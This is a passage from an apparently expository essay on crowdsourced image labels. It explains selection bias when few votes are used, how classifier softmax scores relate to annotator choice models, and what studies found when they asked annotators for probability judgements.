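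Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the components are hard to separate when there are few annotators or few repeated judgements. With one answer per person, a personal interpretation and a momentary slip look the same. When they counted only answers that annotators themselves later rejected, their analysis had no separate term for occasion-specific noise, so it could not distinguish a real change of mind from an inattentive review.

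None of these models includes the list of options or the pay, so predicting what happens when either changes still requires a choice model. The Dawid–Skene model may do as well as a choice model, or better, at finding the most likely label in data already collected.

### How a few votes mislead

The share of annotators who tick a picture is a natural estimate of how strongly people in general favor the class. For any picture chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average, even with ten votes, but it becomes biased when someone uses the same votes to choose the picture.

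*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* explains this with coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and the coins in another are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. Their results are identical to those of the first pile, but if they were flipped ten more times, they would land heads only about half the time.

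Recht and colleagues did something similar when they built a new test set for ImageNet. They wanted new pictures from Flickr with the same selection frequencies as the old ones, and measured those frequencies with about ten annotators per picture. Unfiltered search results contain many poor pictures, whereas the ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of selection. If seven out of ten annotators select a picture, that result is therefore more likely to overestimate the true selection frequency for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

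The paper works out the size of the effect in a simplified case. Let s be the share of all possible annotators who would tick a picture. Suppose the density of s is proportional to s(1 − s) among Flickr pictures, with a mean of 0.5, and to s²(1 − s) among ImageNet pictures, with a mean of 0.6. After seven ticks out of ten, the expected value of s is (7 + 2) / (10 + 4) = 0.643 for a Flickr picture and (7 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.667 for an ImageNet picture. If the team matches pictures on n votes each, the distribution of s in the new set is a mixture, with weight n/(n + 4) on the ImageNet distribution and the rest on the Flickr distribution.

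| Votes per picture | Share of the new set with Flickr's distribution | Mean true frequency in the new set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 9% | 0.591 |
| no limit | 0% | 0.600 |

The real data behaved the same way. Recht and colleagues measured an average selection frequency of 71% for ImageNet's pictures and 73% for the new ones. The replication study measured both sets again with 40 annotators per picture and found 85.2% and 80.7%. Both figures rose, probably because it screened its workers and changed the mix of pictures in each grid, but the new pictures' average went from 2 points above ImageNet's to 4.5 points below.

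A check using Recht and colleagues' own votes is not affected by the change of workers. The researchers matched pictures on five of the votes and used the remaining votes as a test. The five votes overstated the true average by 2 to 3 percentage points. Matching on five votes instead of ten also widened the gap in classifiers' accuracy between the two test sets from 12 to 14 points.

That gap was 11.7 points in the original comparison. Reweighting the new pictures with the 40 votes reduced it to 5.7 points. Forty votes still leave some bias, and two ways of correcting for it reduced the gap to 4.6 points and 3.6 points (the 3.6 figure has a margin of error of 1.5). Most of the apparent weakness of classifiers on new pictures therefore came from a difference in how readily people accepted the labels.

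The same bias affects an analyst who converts votes into utilities. Ten ticks out of ten give infinite log-odds, which would mean that no annotator could ever leave the picture blank. With the ImageNet distribution from the simplified case, the expected frequency after ten ticks is 13/15, or 0.87, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.9/β. An analyst who looks only at the pictures with the most ticks and skips this adjustment will overestimate how decisive annotators are.

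### What a classifier's scores estimate

Training a classifier on labels already fits a choice model, although few people describe it that way. For each picture x, a typical classifier computes a score f(y, x) for every class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f(y, x)) / (sum of exp(f(z, x)) over all classes z)

This is the softmax choice formula with f(y, x) in place of β u(y, x). Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(y | x) over the recorded labels. If the labels are independent, the probability the model gives to the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities, and minus the log of that product is the sum of the −log P(y | x) terms. The scores with the lowest cross-entropy therefore make the recorded labels most probable, so they are the maximum-likelihood fit.

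The same holds when a picture has several votes. If n(y) of n annotators chose y, the picture contributes the sum over y of −n(y) log P(y | x) to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to f(y, x) to zero gives P(y | x) = n(y)/n. With a 7 to 3 split, the two scores therefore differ by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. A real classifier won't match every picture's vote shares exactly, since it has to give similar pictures similar scores and training usually stops before the fit is perfect.

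The scores describe the process that produced the labels, and may not match any person's preferences. If seven annotators are certain of one class and three are certain of the other, the inferred utility gap is 0.85/β, but no annotator has that gap. The scores aren't an average of the annotators' utilities either. Suppose half the annotators have a gap of 4 at β = 1 and choose the better class 98% of the time, while the other half have a gap of 0 and choose it 50% of the time. The pooled share is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05, although the average gap is 2.

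Steps before or after the annotators' choices also affect the scores. Recording only the majority label from nine votes makes the annotators' choices seem less noisy than they are. If each annotator chooses a class with probability 0.7, that class wins a nine-person vote 90% of the time. A classifier trained on many similar pictures labeled this way learns a gap of 2.2 between the class scores instead of 0.85, as though β were 2.6 times as high.

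ImageNet's search queries can also create an apparent preference between labels. In the earlier example, the Norfolk query was three times as likely as the Norwich query to find a photograph that workers would confirm as either breed. A classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn to score "Norfolk terrier" higher than "Norwich terrier" by log 3, or about 1.1, for such a photograph. Under the softmax formula, this difference counts as a preference, although it comes entirely from the search engines.

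### Asking annotators how sure they are

A requester can also ask annotators for their probabilities directly. Collins and colleagues give an extreme example of the information lost when annotators give only a single label. Suppose every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows one class and 49% sure that it shows another. If each names the more likely class, the labels are unanimous and don't reflect the annotators' uncertainty.

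Single labels hide more of the annotators' uncertainty when β is higher, because annotators then choose more consistently. If utility is the annotator's belief, and belief in the two classes differs by 0.02, then at β = 5 the odds of naming the likelier class are exp(5 × 0.02), or 1.11 to 1. About 52.5% of annotators would name it, so the labels would reflect their doubt almost perfectly. At β = 100, 88% would name it.

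Collins and colleagues collected 6,200 answers from 248 people about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly ones that the workers in CIFAR-10H had disagreed about. People named the most likely class and gave its probability. They could add a second class with its own probability, and they ticked any classes that the picture definitely didn't show. The averaged answers of about six people per picture resembled the votes of the 51 people in CIFAR-10H. The entropies of the two sets had a correlation of about 0.6.

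Collecting detailed answers took more total time per picture than collecting clicks in CIFAR-10H, even though fewer people were needed. A detailed answer took 32 seconds at the median, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click, so six answers took about 192 seconds per picture and 51 clicks took about 92.

The extra answers were most useful when few annotators were available. Collins and colleagues trained classifiers on each kind of label and used cross-entropy, where lower is better, to measure how well they predicted held-out votes from CIFAR-10H. With one annotator per picture, the cross-entropy was 1.58 after training on the detailed answers and 2.17 after training on single clicks. With all the annotators, the two kinds of label gave almost the same result.

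It is less clear that the probabilities people gave added much. When Collins and colleagues discarded them and split the weight equally between the two classes a person had named, the cross-entropy was 1.30, against 1.29 with the probabilities. The margins of error were several times larger than that difference. The second class a person named may have been more informative than the probability they gave it.

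The wording of the task also makes the probabilities harder to interpret, because annotators were instructed to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. Someone who is sure that a blurred animal is a deer, but expects many others to say "horse", could reasonably have entered 60% for "deer". That number would be a forecast of other people's labels and reveal little about the annotator's own doubt.

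In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) asked for likelihoods on a harder task. Twenty student assistants labeled about 10,500 photographs of animals from 15 classes, chosen because they come in groups of lookalikes, such as jaguars, leopards and cheetahs. The assistants set a slider for each class, and only the relative positions mattered, so sliders at 4 for jaguar, 1 for leopard and 5 for cheetah meant probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Unlike most label collections, this one had an independent ground truth, because several users of a wildlife website had identified each animal.

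The class with the highest slider setting was right in 67% of the roughly 52,000 answers. Annotators were right more often when they were more confident, so the likelihoods were informative, but annotators were overconfident when they claimed to be nearly sure. Some photographs appeared twice, and annotators who answered more consistently across the two showings tended to be more accurate.

Herde and colleagues then trained a classifier with each vote weighted by its likelihoods and compared it with one trained on plain majority votes. The weighting improved accuracy in six of seven versions of the data. In the three versions built to favor wrong answers, it added 5.3 to 9.0 percentage points. In the more realistic versions, which used all the answers or a random selection, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 2.2 points. Annotators who chose the wrong animal had apparently often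 given the right one some likelihood.

Some researchers prefer not to ask annotators for numbers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that people show little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they give numerical confidence intervals. In the study, 480 annotators therefore answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9 that an image might show. Their answers record which digits they are unsure about, but someone who leans heavily toward "yes" and someone with no idea may both answer "unsure". The evidence about intervals also doesn't apply directly to the single probabilities that Collins and colleagues collected.

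Medical images are an obvious place to use probability judgements, because experts are scarce. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) compares them with binary choices for that purpose. Hasan and colleagues found that averaging people's confidence judgements worked better than adopting the more confident person's answer. This fits the overconfidence that Herde and colleagues observed among people who claimed to be nearly sure.

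Asking people for probabilities can also show whether the 7 to 3 split comes from uncertainty or disagreement, without a second round of questions. Ten unsure people would each report about 0.7 for "pickelhaube", while ten people who are certain but disagree would report seven numbers near 1 and three near 0. Both sets average about 0.7, so readers still can't tell the two cases apart if a dataset publishes only the average.

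In principle, stated probabilities could be used to estimate β. Suppose an annotator repeatedly reports 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another, and on separate occasions names the likelier class 73% of the time. If the utility of a label is the annotator's belief in it, exp(0.2β) must equal 0.73/0.27, so β is about 5. But Collins and colleagues asked for the most probable class, and Herde and colleagues took the class with the highest slider as the label. The label in both datasets is therefore the class with the highest stated probability by construction, so neither dataset can be used to measure how often people choose a different class. Estimating β would require asking the same people for labels and probabilities separately, with enough time in between for them to forget their earlier answers.
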